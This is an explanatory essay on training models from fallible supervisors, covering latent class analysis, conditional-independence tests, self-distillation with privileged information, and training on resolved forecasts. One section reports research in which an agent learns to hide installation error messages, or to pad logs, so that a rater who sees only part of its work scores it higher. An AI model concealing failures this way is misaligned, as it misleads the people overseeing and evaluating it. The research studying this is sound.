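Usually nobody knows the true answers, or there would be little need for a fallible supervisor. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test for a disease that has no perfect test. They often apply several imperfect tests to the same patients and infer the error rates from how often the results agree. The student can be one of the tests in such a comparison, because its answers on new cases depend only on its view.

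Two raters are not enough. Suppose the supervisor and the student each say "true" half of the time, half of the claims are true, and the two agree on 68% of them. Here are two explanations of the same data:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 80% | 70% |
| Both are right | 64% | 54% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 14% |
| They agree | 68% | 68% |

If mistakes are as common among true claims as among false ones, both explanations predict the same number of claims for every combination of answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The same agreement could even come from two raters who are each right only half the time.

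We can find how many raters are needed by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free values in the data. With k yes/no raters there are 2ᵏ possible combinations of answers, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data contain 2ᵏ − 1 free values. If the raters are independent given the truth, there are 2k + 1 unknowns: α and β for each rater, and the share of positive cases.

| Raters | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns under independence |
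|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With three raters, there are just enough data to calculate the error rates, and none left to check the assumption of independence. A few patterns of agreement would still contradict it by requiring an impossible value, such as a negative probability. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for this case and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. As with a single supervisor, the answers alone can't show whether the raters are better or worse than chance, so the calculation has to assume that most are better.

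Independence first becomes properly testable with four raters, where six numbers are left over. Write c₁₂ for the covariance between the answers of raters 1 and 2, which measures how far they agree beyond chance. If p is the share of positive cases, independence given the truth implies

c₁₂ = p(1 − p) × (1 − α₁ − β₁) × (1 − α₂ − β₂)

and likewise for every other pair. It follows that

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

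because each product contains all four raters once. If raters 1 and 2 share a prejudice that the others lack, c₁₂ will be too large and the first product will stand out.

However, four raters with the same prejudice can pass this test. Suppose all four judge claims only by the outlet's reputation, and each independently misremembers that reputation 10% of the time. Their answers are independent given the reputation, so every equation holds. The calculation will treat reputation as the truth and estimate that each rater is 90% accurate. In the news example, reputation is unrelated to truth, so they are right only half of the time. If a student that has learned to recognise outlets by their style were added as a fifth rater, the equations would still hold.

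Using more than one population also gives more numbers. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) applies two tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three free numbers, making six, but there are also six unknowns: two error rates per test and one prevalence per population. Again, no numbers are left over to test independence. The method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, whereas a supervisor may well make more mistakes about politics than about health.

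Independence often fails in medicine for reasons that also apply to language models. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, which compares four tests for an infection of sheep and goats, doesn't assume that two of them are independent, because both measure the same biological process. A model can include this dependence, but doing so adds unknowns. Four raters form six pairs, and letting each pair be dependent in each class adds 12 unknowns to the original nine. Only 15 numbers are available to estimate these 21 unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe this problem and propose an algorithm that limits the number of dependence terms.

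The data may not reveal which terms to include. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimated error rates, and that with few tests the usual model checks may not distinguish one form from another. *Latent Class Analysis*, a later paper on diagnosing schistosomiasis, reviews this research and reports that two common forms are typically very difficult to distinguish with up to ten tests. Still, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth, which is how noise-blind training treats the supervisor's labels.

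Knowing the true answers for a few cases helps more than adding raters. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that Albert and Dodd later found that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

### Trying to predict the supervisor's errors

Verified cases also allow a direct test of the separation, which goes as follows:

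1. Draw a random sample of cases and have someone establish the true answers.
2. Separate the cases whose true answer is "yes" from those whose true answer is "no".
3. Within each group, train a model to predict from the student's view which cases the supervisor got wrong, and score it on cases it hasn't seen.
4. Shuffle the supervisor's errors within each group and repeat the third step, many times over, to find out how well the model does by luck.

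Step 2 matters because a supervisor's two error rates usually differ. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, anyone who can tell true claims from false ones can partly predict the errors, even if the separation is perfect.

The sample also has to be random, even though cases where the student and the supervisor disagree are a natural place to spend the budget, since one of them must be wrong. Among true claims on which they disagree, the supervisor said "false" whenever the student said "true", and vice versa. The student's answer would therefore predict the supervisor's errors perfectly in that sample, even if the two are independent in general.

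If the model predicts the errors better than nearly all the shuffled versions, the separation has failed, barring a small chance of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the test shows only that this model found no pattern in this sample. A more capable model might find one, so the predictor should be at least as capable as the student. If whoever checked the answers shares the supervisor's trust in reputable outlets, some of the supervisor's errors will be recorded as correct, and the pattern will be harder to detect.

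### What 500 checked cases can detect

Suppose the experimenter checks 500 claims, half of them true, and finds 100 errors, 50 in each half. She suspects that headlines in capitals are related to the verdict, and half of the claims in each group have one. She compares how often the supervisor said "true" with and without capitals, separately for true and false claims, and averages the two differences. If there is no real difference, the standard error is

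√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.036

With a 5% false-alarm rate, she has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 10 percentage points. Such a pattern could cancel a difference in the clean probability η in the student's ranking. The middle column below shows how large that difference could be, calculated as the difference in verdicts divided by 1 − α − β = 0.6.

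| Difference in how often the supervisor says "true" | Difference in η it can cancel | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 points | 29% |
| 10 points | 17 points | 80% |
| 15 points | 25 points | 99% |
| 24 points (the earlier example with capitals) | 40 points | almost 100% |

So 500 cases are enough to find a large leak but will probably miss a small one. Detecting the 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 2,000 cases.

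These figures assume she knew what to look for. If she tests 1,000 features and tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests, the difference has to be about 17 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If she has a model search for the pattern in half the cases and then tests that pattern on the other half, the difference has to be about 14 points, even if the model finds exactly the right feature.

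Rare patterns are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of claims repeat a certain myth, and the supervisor is wrong about all of them. The sample will contain about five of these claims, and the supervisor will be wrong about each one. The chance of five errors in five ordinary claims is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so someone who already suspected the myth would have good evidence. But if the sample contains 10,000 phrases that each occur in five claims, about three of those phrases will occur only in claims the supervisor got wrong, purely by chance. A student trained on 100,000 labels would have about 1,000 examples of the myth and could easily learn the supervisor's mistake. The student usually has far more labels than the experimenter has checked answers, so it can learn patterns that this test is too weak to detect.

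### Truths that come as scores

The quality of an essay, unlike the truth of a claim, is a matter of degree. If quality is continuous, the no-free-lunch theorem applies even if the experimenter knows every essay's true score. Sorting the scores into a few bands doesn't get round it. Suppose that in one band the weaker half of the essays pass 40% of the time and the stronger half 60%, and that headings appear in 30% of the weaker essays and 70% of the stronger ones. Then essays with headings pass 54% of the time and the others 46%, even if the supervisor pays no attention to headings. The bands have created a dependence that isn't there once we know the exact quality. (If the student only has to say whether an essay belongs in the band, the dependence is real, because then the band is the true answer.)

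The test therefore needs a further assumption, such as smoothness, which means that essays of nearly equal quality have nearly the same chance of passing. Under assumptions of this kind, Neykov and colleagues found the fastest rate at which any test can improve with more data. If the label and the suspected feature each take a few values, halving the smallest detectable dependence takes about 5.7 times as many cases, whereas halving the smallest detectable difference between two groups takes four times as many.

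With smoothness, the experimenter can use narrow bands and shuffle labels within each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this raises the false-alarm rate by at most

L × h × √(2n)

where h is the width of a band and L limits how fast the distribution can change with quality. The guarantee is demanding. With 500 essays, a quality scale from 0 to 1 and L = 1, bands of width 0.01 could add as much as 32 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. Bands of width 0.001 would add at most about 3 points, but most essays would then have a band to themselves, leaving nothing to shuffle them with.

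In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) use the data to set the bands. In the simplest version, the experimenter sorts the essays by quality, pairs neighbours, and swaps labels only within pairs. They prove tighter limits on false alarms than earlier work, and show that using pairs instead of larger groups loses only a limited amount of power when the relationships are smooth.

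*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smoothness assumption with one about direction. For essays, the assumption would be that a better essay is at least as likely as a worse one to get any given grade or higher. The experimenter can then form many pairs, each with a long essay and a slightly better short one. If length makes no difference given quality, the long essay should get the higher grade in no more than half of the pairs, apart from chance and ties. If it does so much more often, the supervisor's grades depend on length. The method controls the rate of false alarms exactly at any sample size, without requiring the paired essays to be close in quality. But it will miss a modest preference for length if the short essays are so much better that they still usually get the higher grade.

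Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts the grade and the length separately from the true quality, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Neither prediction has to be very accurate. The main condition is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The test can miss a dependence that averages out, as when a supervisor favours length in weak essays and penalises it equally in strong ones. For a view with many features, they test each feature and use the largest result, with a threshold that allows for the number of features.

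The experimenter can also test conditional independence if she knows how the suspected feature is distributed given the truth, which she can ensure by setting the feature herself. For example, she could put a random half of the headlines in capitals before the supervisor reads them. The capitals are then unrelated to the truth, so any difference in verdicts between the capitalised headlines and the rest shows that the supervisor's errors depend on the capitals. She doesn't need any checked answers for this. But the experiment detects only features that influence the supervisor directly. In the earlier example, the supervisor was reacting to the outlet, not the capitals. Randomising the capitals would break their link with the outlet, so the experiment would show no difference, while a student trained on the original headlines would still learn the bias.

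## Privileged information, and teachers who see more than their students

Suppose an experimenter has separated the two views and finds no sign of a leak. The student can't learn the supervisor's errors from evidence it never sees, but most of the supervisor's knowledge came from that evidence too. Researchers who work on "privileged information" study how much such a student can still learn. They call the supervisor a teacher, and usually study one that makes few mistakes.

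There are four common arrangements of who sees what:

| Arrangement | Supervisor sees | Student sees in training | Student sees in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Training-only information | Everything | Everything | Part |
| Informed teacher | Everything | Part | Part |
| Partly blind rater | Part | Everything | Everything |

In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor and student received the same inputs. The news supervisor has information that its student lacks, but it can still make errors when an outlet's reputation is misleading.

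### Extra information during training

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, studied learners that get extra information about each training example that is unavailable after training. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives a medical example adapted from their paper. The task is to predict the outcome of a treatment in a year from a patient's current symptoms. During training, the learner can also study records of how past patients' symptoms developed over the first three months, but its final rule can use only current symptoms.

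The extra records help the learner recognize patients who are exceptions to a good rule. Without the records, those patients look like evidence against the rule. When some rule fits every example, a learner's error typically falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. When no rule does, the gap between the learner's error and that of the best available rule typically falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, getting within one percentage point of the best rule takes about 100 examples in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If the learner can tell from the records which patients are exceptions, it can discount them and may learn almost as fast as in the first case. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions under which privileged information makes learning much faster.

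Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe how a teacher can speed up learning by correcting the student's measure of similarity between examples or by transferring knowledge to it directly. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) argue that giving some examples more weight than others can outperform SVM+, the original algorithm for privileged information, when there is enough data for choosing the weights.

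In the news example, the privileged information could be a note listing which claims the supervisor researched. A learner given this note during training could ignore the labels that were based on reputation.

### From privileged information to distillation

In distillation, a student learns from another model's probabilities instead of from plain yes/no answers. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this with privileged information:

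1. Train a teacher on the privileged information and the correct answers.
2. Record the probabilities that the teacher gives for each training case.
3. Train a student that sees only the ordinary information to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is ordinary distillation when both see the same input and the student is much smaller. A teacher that sees a privileged description can instead be simpler than the student. Lopez-Paz's thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), explains that a rich description lets a simple teacher find complex patterns in little data.

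In this procedure, the student never handles the privileged information, which is available only during training, and learns instead from a teacher that has seen it. The information can still help the student learn from fewer cases. Suppose that, judging by their text alone, each of a set of claims is 30% likely to be true, and that the teacher's evidence raises the probability to 60% for a quarter of them and lowers it to 20% for the rest. The correct answers and the teacher's probabilities both average 0.3, but the answers have a variance of 0.21 and the probabilities have a variance of only 0.03. The student therefore needs about a seventh as many cases to learn the figure of 0.3 equally precisely if it learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than the answers.

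If the teacher's evidence settled every claim, its probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and the student would learn no faster than from the correct answers. So the best-informed teacher isn't necessarily the most helpful one. *A Selective Survey on Versatile Knowledge Distillation Paradigm for Neural Network Models* (2020) notes that Lopez-Paz and colleagues also found cases where distilling privileged information didn't work. Even when distillation works, the student in this example only reaches 0.3 sooner, and it never learns which quarter of the claims are 60% likely to be true.

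### The student learns an average

In 2026, informed teachers became a popular way to train language models to reason. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the literature on "on-policy self-distillation" at more than two hundred works. In this method, one model plays both roles:

1. As the student, the model reads a problem and writes an attempt at a solution.
2. As the teacher, the same model reads the problem, a reference solution and the attempt so far. At each point in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next word.
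3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher starts out no more capable than the student, but it has more information.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the best possible student learns from such a teacher. Write z for everything the student can see, R for what only the teacher sees, and A for the teacher's choice of next word. Let q be the teacher's probabilities, p the student's, and q̄ the average of q over every hidden R that could accompany z. Then

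average of KL(q ‖ p) = I(A; R | z) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The term I(A; R | z) is the information the teacher's choice carries about R for somebody who already knows z. The student can't change that term, so the best it can do is set p equal to q̄.

Suppose the teacher reads a hidden document and answers "true" with probability 0.9 if the document supports a claim and 0.1 if it contradicts it. If the document supports 30% of claims that look like this one, the best student answers "true" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The remaining loss is about 0.46 bits per claim, and more training can't reduce it. Some loss remains whenever the teacher's choices depend on hidden information. In the news example, the student's score is likewise an average over the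 outlets and research findings that could accompany a text.

Hossain and colleagues point out that a problem usually determines its own solution, so a capable enough student could work out the hidden text for itself. To find out how much the hidden solution helps in practice, they took students' attempts at mathematics problems and cut them off at various points. The same model then continued from there, with or without extra information. This is how often it reached the right answer:

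| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7 billion parameters | Failed attempts, 4 billion | Successful attempts, 1.7 billion | Successful attempts, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Reference solution (the teacher) | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

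The teacher's advantage was almost entirely on failed attempts, where it was 40 points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger one. Much of it came from knowing the answer. On problems where the solution didn't give the answer elsewhere, removing the answer left the larger model only about a point better than the student.

About 70% of ordinary self-distillation takes place on attempts that never reach a correct answer, where the student is least able to imitate the teacher. In the main comparison, ordinary self-distillation raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.0 at 4 billion and 0.1 at 8 billion. When Hossain and colleagues trained the student only on attempts that reached the correct answer, the gains were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points. Most of these figures come from single training runs. When the ordinary method was given more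 training, the two methods were practically tied at 4 billion parameters and about one point apart at 8 billion.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

The average can be useless even when the teacher never makes a mistake. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove this in *PAST* with a puzzle solved by any string of T identical bits. An untrained student picks each bit by tossing a fair coin and so succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which is 1 in 512 for ten bits.

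The teacher sees the student's whole attempt, including its last bit, and always recommends a copy of that last bit. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would solve the puzzle every time. But when the student chooses an earlier bit, the last one is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so to the student, the teacher recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already chooses that way, so distillation changes nothing, however long it continues.

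The student could solve the puzzle without the hidden bit by repeating its own first bit, but the averaged advice never teaches it to. If it had instead studied strings written by the teacher, it would have seen only 000… and 111…, and could have learned that rule at once. So what a student learns from an informed teacher depends on both what the teacher knows and whose attempts the teacher comments on.

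The puzzle is contrived, and Feng and colleagues also show when the student can learn something from what only the teacher sees. They rate each possible next word by the student's chance of success if it chooses that word and then continues as usual. If the teacher's recommendations raise this rating on average, over everything the student can't see, the averaged recommendation raises it by the same amount. In their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, showing the teacher the student's complete attempt raised the final score by 0.6 points over ordinary self-distillation. Adapting the teacher to the student without showing it the attempt added 0.1 points, and doing both added 5.6.

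### Hidden errors and hidden knowledge

Averaging removes the supervisor's knowledge along with its biases. Suppose a claim's text makes it 30% likely to be true, but the supervisor's research has shown that it is true. The student scores the claim 0.38, as it does every other claim with similar text, so the score doesn't depend on the outlet's reputation or the result of the research. The supervisor judges 80% of such claims correctly, whereas a student that calls them all false is correct on 70%. Whether withholding the evidence is worthwhile depends on how much information it loses and how much bias it removes.

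The student keeps only what it can predict from its own view, such as a general distrust of claims about miracle diets, whether that distrust comes from research or prejudice. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a system that advises a financial research agent built by Koyluoglu's employer. A teacher saw graded answers and records of the agent's attempts, and wrote the advice that would have helped. A small model then learned to write such advice from the question alone, which raised the agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6%. The small model learned general rules well, such as which instruction fixes which kind of mistake. A fact about one question helped only when the small model could read it in the question. Koyluoglu also cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the hidden information was a rule shared by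 all inputs and failed when it was the answer to a single problem.

One can also train the teacher to rely less on what the student can't reproduce. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train teacher and student together and penalise the teacher for diverging too far from the student. On two tool-use benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter student outperformed models trained by standard methods, including one that had learned from a stronger model's full reasoning. But the student learned from rewards for completing tasks as well as from the teacher. The method also requires a teacher that can be retrained, which is difficult if the teacher is a person.

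*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Gains were modest and depended on the model and settings. In one comparison, the teacher reasoned at length while the student trained with long reasoning switched off. When tested with long reasoning switched on, the student's average score rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. A teacher without the reference solution raised it to 55.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on privileged information. When teacher and student both reasoned at length, the score fell to 50.7%.

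*DOPD* (2026) compares giving extra information to only the teacher, only the student, or both. When only one had it, the student improved slightly faster at first but then got worse, and its answers became much less varied. When both had it, the student improved less than it did with no extra information. Sharing the teacher's evidence with the student therefore isn't a reliable fix either, at least if the student learns to depend on information it won't have later.

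### Learning to sound certain

An informed teacher can also teach its student to assert things the student can't know. Suppose a teacher reads factory records and writes "the factory cut 300 jobs" in one case and "the factory cut 40 jobs" in another. The student can't see the records, but it learns that a number follows "cut". If the teacher never writes "I don't know", the student imitates it best by making up a plausible number.

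Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether students pick up a teacher's confidence along with its skills. The models had to state how confident they were after each answer. These are the results for one self-distillation method:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science questions | 31.0% | 49.1% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
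| Qwen, tool use | 64.7% | 67.6% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| Olmo, science questions | 33.8% | 45.2% | 83.1% | 88.2% |
| Olmo, tool use | 54.4% | 67.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

Confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two narrowed. On science questions, Qwen's gap fell from about 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues' own figures therefore don't fully support their conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse.

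Zhang and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by counting how often a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen on tool use, this fell from 40% to 9%, because the model gave almost every answer near-certain confidence. For Olmo on the same task, it rose from 35% to 50%. So there is good evidence that students learn to sound certain, but it is mixed on whether their confidence becomes less informative.

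Part of the problem is that the teacher's confidence reflects its own chance of being correct. A teacher that can see the solution is right to be nearly certain, but a student that copies this confidence without seeing the solution will be overconfident, even if it learns the teacher's average confidence exactly.

The method of comparing probabilities can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues used the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), under which the best student matches the teacher's average log-odds instead of its average probability. Suppose the teacher writes "certain" with probability 0.99 in 80% of cases and 0.3 in the rest. The teacher's average probability is 0.85, but the student that minimises the reverse divergence writes "certain" with probability 0.97. Robert and Qader explain that, in general, the forward divergence pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, while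 the reverse pushes it to settle on one option. Hossain and colleagues used a version of the forward divergence and found that ordinary self-distillation left the student's word choice less concentrated than their modified method did, as the averaging result would predict.

Zhang and colleagues propose having the student attempt each problem several times and training it to state its success rate as its confidence. This left Qwen slightly underconfident on science questions, where its mean confidence fell to 38% and its accuracy was 50%. On tool use, confidence and accuracy were both about 70%. The remedy works because the student's success rate depends only on what the student can see. But computing that rate requires a way to check the answers, which a fallible supervisor may not provide.

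### When the supervisor sees less than the student

A rater who sees only part of what a model has done creates the opposite problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. (This is Leon Lang, not the Hunter Lang whose theory of expansion appeared earlier.)

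In their example, an AI agent installs software while a rater reads the log. If an installation fails, the agent can suppress the error message, so an empty log could mean either that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install anything. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they will score it at −0.6. Training then rewards the agent for hiding a failure, because doing so raises its score by 4.4 points even though the actual result is 1 point worse.

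A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater takes silence to mean the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. Leon Lang and colleagues call hiding the error "deceptive inflation" and producing the unwanted logs "overjustification".

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training on such feedback makes a model worse than the best one available. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.) The reason is simple bookkeeping:

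how good a model looks = how good it is + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a model looks better than the truly best one, the rater must be overestimating it by more than the best one, or underestimating it by less.

Averaging also happens here, but by the rater. When the log is empty, the rater averages over everything that could have produced it, while the agent knows what actually happened. The agent therefore has the information it needs to learn exactly when the rater's average is too generous, and to exploit those mistakes. A student with an informed teacher can't do this, because it lacks the information to tell which labels are wrong.

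One response is to interpret the feedback using a model of what the rater could see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, though Leon Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The approach requires knowing what the rater believes about the parts they can't see. Even then, the feedback may not determine which behaviour is better. If a clean installation and one with error messages switched off leave identical logs, the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two. A learner could therefore assign a very high value to switching the messages off without contradicting any of the feedback.

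Leon Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap judgements based on partial logs with some expensive ones from raters who see everything, or letting raters question the model about what it did. The second option requires a reliable way to find out what the model knows, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

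## Training on outcomes that resolve after the prediction

Suppose a newspaper reports in June that a factory will employ fewer people by the end of the year. A supervisor judging the claim in June might rely on the newspaper's reputation. In January, the factory's payroll shows whether the claim was true, regardless of that reputation. The January figure can serve as the label for the student's forecast if the student makes that forecast from what was known in June.

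The label here comes from an outcome that is not known until after the student's prediction. If the payroll figure is right, S equals Y, so α and β are both zero and there are no errors for the student to learn. The experimenter has to withhold only information from after the prediction date. The student can see everything that existed in June, including the newspaper's name, and it will learn to trust reputable newspapers to the extent that later events confirm their reports. Splitting a text into two views, or giving extra evidence to a teacher, would deny the student some of this information.

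### Why the true probability scores best

The outcome is only a yes or a no, but the student should learn to state a probability. A scoring rule makes this possible by turning a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is (p − Y)², where p is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70% chance, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
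|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if η is the event's chance given what the student can see, the average penalty is

(p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The student controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals η. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if forecasting the true probability gives a better average score than any other forecast. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

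Many natural-looking scoring rules don't reward honest probabilities. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty for an event with a 70% chance would be 0.7 − 0.4p, where p is the forecast, and the student would do best by claiming certainty. Rewarding only correct answers gives the student no reason to state an honest probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried this on questions with free-text answers in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, and the model's stated probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by claiming no confidence in anything. Rewarding only the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding the two rewards together worked best. The bonus for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives the model no reason to misstate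 it.

Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can favour the wrong forecast. A common method has the student attempt each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction is harmless but the division can change which forecast training favours. Suppose the attempts cluster around the correct forecast of 0.7. Their scores then vary more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division shrinks the updates from a "no" more than those from a "yes". By the paper's formula, the favoured forecast rises to about 0.84. Once the attempts cluster there, it rises to 0.93, and so on towards certainty. In the paper's experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, which worsened the Brier score but left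 accuracy about the same.

### Chance in the world and error in the label

If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, the label "no" is correct, and 0.7 was still the best forecast. The student should report this kind of uncertainty, but errors in the label distort its forecast. If the recorded outcome is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the formula for noisy labels puts the student's forecast at 0.66 instead of 0.7. A poor Brier score can therefore come from unpredictable events, bad labels or a bad forecaster.

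Chance averages out over many unrelated events, but events in the same few months are often related. Hundreds of questions about American policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 election. A student trained on them could learn who won and treat the result as something it should have foreseen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that learning who won an election also reveals who won the primaries. Training on questions in date order avoids this, but they argue that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

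### Future-as-Label

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, applied the idea to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a certain date, leaving out any with a missing or ambiguous timestamp.
2. Using only those articles, write a yes/no question about an event that should be settled later.
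3. Have the student read the question and relevant articles from before the date, reason about them, and give a probability.
4. Have a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later sources and record what happened. Discard the question if the answer isn't clear.
5. Reward the student with the log score, compared with the average of its four attempts at the question.

Turtel and colleagues call the model in the fourth step the "resolver". It never sees the student's forecasts, and it doesn't change during training. The events had already happened when training began, so nobody had to wait for them.

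The student trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions had later dates and included 500 from the same procedure and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Calibration error, in the table below, is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated questions: Brier score | Generated questions: calibration error |
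|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, several forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the generated questions, it improved the Brier score by 19%. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. However, answering "50%" to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model was a very weak baseline.

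All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of data, and the paper links to its platform for generating it. Turtel and colleagues state that every training event was settled after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and came out in April 2025. The text it learned from could therefore have covered the training events and some of the test events. It probably didn't pick up many of the outcomes, since it usually treats questions about 2024 as questions about the future, and a model that had memorized many outcomes would have scored better than 0.247 before training.

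### Results from other groups

Ye and colleagues, who work at Georgia Tech and Amazon, ran a cleaner test. Every event they trained on happened after the release of their base model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes. The student searched an archive of dated news for itself, and forecast each event at several dates before it was settled. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These questions can have more than two answers, which puts the scores on a different scale. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771 and 0.680.)

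Ye and colleagues also investigated where the gains came from. They gave several models the articles that the student had found before and after training, and asked them to forecast from those articles alone. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained students read the same articles, the trained student's score was better by about 0.06. So the student improved mostly by judging evidence better, and less by finding better evidence. Its forecasts were still worse than the crowd's.

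Chandak and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news. The trained model was competitive with much larger models on questions from May to August 2025, after the model's release. A company-written post, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, reports that training on about 10,000 resolved questions made a 120-billion-parameter model marginally better than the leading models of the time.

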